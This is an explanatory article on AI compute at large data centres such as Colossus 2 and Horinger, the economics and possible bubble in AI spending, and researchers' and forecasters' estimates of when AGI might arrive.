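Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the share could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is not the largest in China.

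Colossus 2 could draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. Measured by power alone, the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle is slightly larger, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Colossus 2 could reach 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027. SemiAnalysis based its forecast on how quickly SpaceX is installing power equipment, and the chips may be installed more slowly.

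Colossus 2 uses about 850 watts per H100-equivalent and Horinger about 2,100, so Huawei needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's estimates of the cost per H100-equivalent, about $32,000 and $79,000, differ by the same factor. They are weak evidence about prices because both come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI inferred them from power.

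The two countries also face different shortages. SpaceX put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to get power quickly. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. A large part of Huawei's problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

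### From chips and electricity to training compute

Here is roughly how long Colossus 2 would take to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations if it did nothing else:

1. Each chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so 440,000 of them can do 2.2 × 10²¹.
2. Suppose the chips are busy 80% of the time, the figure ChinaTalk assumes for training.
3. Suppose that a busy chip reaches 30% of its peak. Chips spend time waiting for data, and training often uses more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones for which Epoch AI gives the peak speed.
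4. The real rate is then 2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 4.6 × 10²⁵ per day.
5. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4.6 × 10²⁵ gives 2.2 days.

On the same assumptions, Horinger would take a month. Colossus 2 could repeat GPT-3's entire training run in ten minutes.

The run would also be cheap by industry standards. If SpaceX spreads the $35.8 billion over five years, the site costs about $20 million a day, or $43 million for the run. If cooling adds 40% to the computers' power use, the run would need about 70 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $5 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. These sums fit the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic gave as the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the bill, so it limits companies mainly because a new supply takes so long to arrange.

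### Better models from smaller runs

Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some models took far less than 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. GPT-4.5, which was much weaker than these models, took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025.

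Better methods explain much of the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a single scale much like the ECI and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute one year later. GPT-4.5 came out about 21 months before the end of November 2026, and at that rate efficiency would improve by a factor of 6 to the power 1.75, or about 23, over the period. A run of 10²⁶ operations with late-2026 methods would therefore match a run of 2.3 × 10²⁷ with GPT-4.5's methods, ten times what OpenAI is thought to have used for that model.

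Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because the compute total for a finished model leaves out the experiments that produced the method. It may also leave out the compute for a larger model whose outputs served as training data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that regulators often overlook such uses, and that pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. McCandlish similarly argues that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable models, so since June Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

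### Where the compute goes

Anthropic's final training runs need only a small part of its computing capacity. In May 2026 the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX site with about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). On the assumptions above, that site alone could do a run of 10²⁶ operations every nine days, or about 40 a year. Anthropic releases far fewer models than that, and it also uses part of Colossus 2.

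Experiments take much of the rest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving users. A minority of the research money went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Researchers try many ideas, most of which fail. Some ideas that work in a small model stop working in a large one, so researchers test them repeatedly at increasing sizes.

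Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, because each problem takes many long attempts. A growing share of research compute runs AI agents that do research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time on its internal platform. In one week of July, safety work took 6% of the company's research compute, and 12% of the part that agents directed. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less compute than training a large model, so these shares don't measure effort very well.

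Serving users can easily take more computation than training. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would need 10²⁶ operations to process fifty trillion tokens, as much as the whole training run. A million customers, each using a million tokens a day, would reach that total in 50 days.

Spending on compute can therefore keep growing while training runs stay the same size. A more efficient method makes each experiment more informative and each answer cheaper, which are both reasons to buy more chips. Companies also have to order capacity before they know how much they will need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts. The biggest spenders also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements and renting computers to other businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs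 don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI.

### Revenue, losses and the fall in share prices

OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales expressed as a yearly rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that this was roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI maintains that it is "rapidly growing". Press reports in September gave $70 billion, but Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure had been raised to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The two companies' published revenues are therefore not directly comparable.

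In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned.

Investors had become nervous by then. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After falling again on December 4, the Nasdaq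 stood slightly below its level of a month earlier.

### What investors are paying for

Some investors may be paying for AGI in the economic sense. People worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year from work. If AI systems did a tenth of that work and their suppliers kept a quarter of its value, the suppliers would earn $1.5 trillion a year, about twice what the five American companies are spending in 2026. An investor who gives this outcome a reasonable chance can accept years of losses.

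Investors could be right about AGI and still lose money on it. Their return depends heavily on timing, because chips installed in 2026 will be out of date by the early 2030s, and AGI in 2040 would do little for the people who bought them. It also depends on who keeps the profits. If methods really improve sixfold a year, a rival can match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute, and competition may pass most of the gains on to customers.

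The case for the build-out based on ordinary demand doesn't depend on AGI, because customers already want more than some companies can supply. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Anthropic had frequent outages in the spring, and its attempts to save capacity accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times. The article also reports that xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1 and that Anthropic took the whole site, which suggests there was no glut of computing capacity.

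But demand has to grow much further. If the five companies spent $764 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually have to recover $764 billion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. OpenAI's annualised revenue is 6.5% of that. It would reach $450 billion if it tripled in each of the next two years, but would stay near $50 billion if it grew only as fast as it did in the autumn of 2026. AI subscriptions don't have to cover everything, because some of the equipment pays for itself through better advertising and general cloud services.

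People who call the boom a bubble often accept that the technology is useful. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and many of them went bankrupt. The internet later grew enough to use much of the cable, but mostly after the original owners had lost their money. AI chips would be less useful to later owners, because they go out of date in a few years while cable lasts for decades. Sceptics also point to suppliers that invest in their own customers, since a chip maker's sales look healthier than they are if it has lent or given the buyer the money.

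Demand from existing customers seems a good explanation for the capacity running now, but it explains the plans for 2027 much less well. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX expects to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027, roughly as much as Google built from 1999 to 2026. They consider this possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. No company has shown revenue that would justify building on that scale, so whoever finances it has to expect AI to become far more valuable very soon. The bubble argument is strongest against these plans and against companies such as OpenAI that still depend on outside money to pay their bills.

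### How far a financial squeeze would slow research

A funding squeeze would mainly stop companies from adding more chips. Those already installed would keep running, because their owners have paid for them and electricity costs little by comparison. Even a bankrupt company's creditors would do better to rent the chips out than to switch them off.

It would also change how they use the chips they have. They would probably cut research first, because experiments don't bring in cash the way customers do. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter and took in $10 billion in revenue. If it could spend no more than its revenue, and serving customers and running the business took $5 billion a quarter, its research budget would fall from about $15.9 billion to $5 billion, a cut of more than two-thirds.

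Comparisons with China give a rough idea of the delay. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work Heffernan cites, estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would by itself put American companies about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of compute would delay a company by a little over three months, and OpenAI's cut would delay it by five to six. Chinese companies have closed about half of the 13-month gap, according to the same analysis, by training on the outputs of American models. A leading company has no better model to train on, so the full 13 months is the better basis for estimating OpenAI's delay.

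A lasting freeze would matter more than a single cut. The compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is about two doublings a year, so a freeze would remove between six and seven months of progress every year and leave a little under half the old pace. Ho and colleagues' figure gives a similar result. With sixfold gains from algorithms and 4.1-fold growth in compute, algorithms supply about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and only that share would continue.

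Both calculations assume that researchers would keep improving algorithms as quickly with a fixed stock of chips, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that shortages are holding back Chinese developers. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, which is some evidence for the assumption, though Anthropic was adding chips throughout. Anthropic's research agents also need chips, so a shortage would leave the company with fewer experiments and fewer agents to run them.

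## What researchers and forecasters estimate

Anyone who pays for data centres on this scale is betting on when AI will become far more valuable, and several groups have tried to estimate how close that is. Some have scored existing models against a definition of AGI, and others have forecast the year it will arrive. The forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They differ partly because people define AGI differently, but more because people disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

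### A score out of 100

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models against their definition of AGI, which gives ten points to each of ten abilities:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
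| Retrieving them | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is divided into narrower skills that are scored separately. Memory retrieval has six points for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil, and four for avoiding invented facts. One question for the second skill is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought there. Both models got four points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask the model about a film it watched the previous weekend.

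GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, 30 points more than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. At that pace, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 on storing memories, retrieving them and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points it is missing. A model with full marks on the other seven abilities and no progress on these three would score 77.

The scores are also old, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still uses them. Updating them takes work because people have to mark the tasks from Hendrycks and colleagues by hand. The best models would almost certainly score higher now. GPT-5 missed a reasoning point for working out an unstated rule from feedback on right and wrong guesses, and later models do something close to this in the games of ARC-AGI-3.

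The total depends on several choices that the underlying psychology doesn't settle. Aguilera Briones lists the weights, how human tests are adapted to machines, the rules about memory and how the scores are added up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores. With a simple average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch, from their initial list of 16. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its total would fall from 57 to about 36.

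### Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, published a survey with 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents worked at universities, where few people can train very large models and many study alternatives to them. The question was about scaling and gave no date, so a person could answer this way and still expect AGI soon. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, described a similar consensus in 2026 but think AGI may come within a decade or less.

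The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks for dates. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The researchers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

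- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, by the standards of 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the 2050 estimate is conditional on AGI arriving this century, the experts' overall chance by that year is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058, if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Both calculations are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

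Asking what a panel will agree on is also different from asking what is true. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say the institute had to revise an earlier report after misframing a question of this kind.

The panel has underestimated the speed of progress on some nearer-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened in September 2026. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes (Marcus's figure was about four hours). Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions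 that resolve within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can forecast 2047.

Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, the public figure was 44%. These figures are not forecasts of AGI, because a system could make a great discovery and still fail at ordinary office work. On average, the staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28% of theirs.

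TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news article, reports that about a quarter of both Anthropic staff and the public think AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten of the staff expect this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Because the two groups rate current AI similarly, the gap isn't simply due to the staff knowing more about today's models. They may know more about how fast models are improving, since they try new ones early. They also chose to work at an AI company, whose value depends on what people expect of AI. Many of the public have little experience with the tools, but that explains only part of the gap, since even Americans in technical jobs who use AI regularly expected it to do 40% of their work.

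### Four people's reasons

A survey's median leaves out the reasons individual forecasters give. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, compared their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026).

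| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | 90% within ten years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

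Patel's estimate has changed a great deal. In June 2025 he wrote *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, and early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026) explains the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Mathematics showed him that models can persistently search through known ideas and combine them when results are easy to check. He thinks AI research is mostly this kind of work, because experiments can show whether a new method helps without a theory of why. For example, researchers had most of the transformer's parts before they invented it, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

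In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls current models worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He claims that narrow skill at AI research will still be enough to lead to general ability, because it could compress as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

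Cindy Wu objected that finding a measure models can't game is most of the work. Patel answered that researchers already have good ones, such as the loss on unseen text or the speed at which a model masters a new video game. He added that much of the progress in pretraining came from better data, produced mainly by filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This answer is good for pretraining but weaker for the training that follows, since Patel himself had argued in June that companies still hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each new skill. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because AI products sponsor his podcast.

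Erdil accepts that AI is improving quickly, and he expects that models in 2027 will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts that AI will cause an explosion of progress by improving software alone, because the gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips and real data. He thinks the evidence justifies a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, in which extra horsepower was only one of many changes that had to happen together.

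Comparing medians makes this disagreement look larger than it is. Someone who gives an explosion a 51% chance before 2029 has a median before 2029. Someone who gives it 20% and spreads the rest over the following decades could easily have a median of 2040. Their medians are more than ten years apart, but they differ by only about 30 percentage points on the chance of an explosion before 2029. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that governments need a plan in either case. Each works for an organisation with a stake in the answer. Google would lose from a pause in development, which Erdil thinks would be premature, and the AI Futures Project is known for its warnings.

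Lambert's position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) is close to Erdil's. He expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed for large training runs. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models very different in kind.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models are the right starting point for general intelligence. He argues that they learn what a person would say next, while an animal learns what happens when it acts and has goals that make some results better than others. A language model also stops learning once its training ends. Sutton therefore expects general intelligence to come from systems that learn continually from their own experience. LeCun shares his doubts about language models but would start from world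 models. Both researchers have spent years developing the approaches they recommend.

When Patel raised Sutton's view in February, Amodei replied that the difference probably doesn't matter. According to thezvi, Amodei said that models start out as blank slates in a way that people don't, and that learning from a prompt falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems gives models some experience of their own, which weakens Sutton's objection. The objection would be much weaker if models steadily improved at a job over several months without retraining.

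### Definitions, evidence and changing dates

Forecasters give different dates partly because they define AGI differently. LEAP's AGI has to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, so one profession where AI still lags could delay it for years. Kokotajlo's milestone is narrower and covers only AI research. In early 2026, AI systems did not meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Benjamin Todd compared four definitions and found that AI met none of them.

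But differences in definition can't explain why Patel's date is so early. The AI he forecasts must match the best expert in every field, which is harder than beating a professional at the 90th percentile, yet he expects it about 20 years before the median LEAP expert does. The gap is partly because the LEAP panel answered in the spring, before AI had solved any Millennium Prize Problem and while the best models still scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. Patel's own estimate moved by years in a few months as that evidence came in. Erdil, though, had seen the same results by late November and kept a median of 2040. He and Patel still disagree about how far success on work that can be checked will extend to other work.

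Most forecasters whose views are on record did not move their AGI dates steadily in one direction. In 2025, after the excitement over the first reasoning models, many moved their dates later. The researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AGI was still a decade away, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025, then brought them forward in the first months of 2026. It used a common definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, so a change of definition is unlikely to explain the reversal. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the same reversal among experts more widely.

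LEAP's members changed their minds more slowly. In the summer of 2025, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. By the following spring, the average among experts who answered both times had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier in August, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and revised them again in November after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks many of the November changes were overdue, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.
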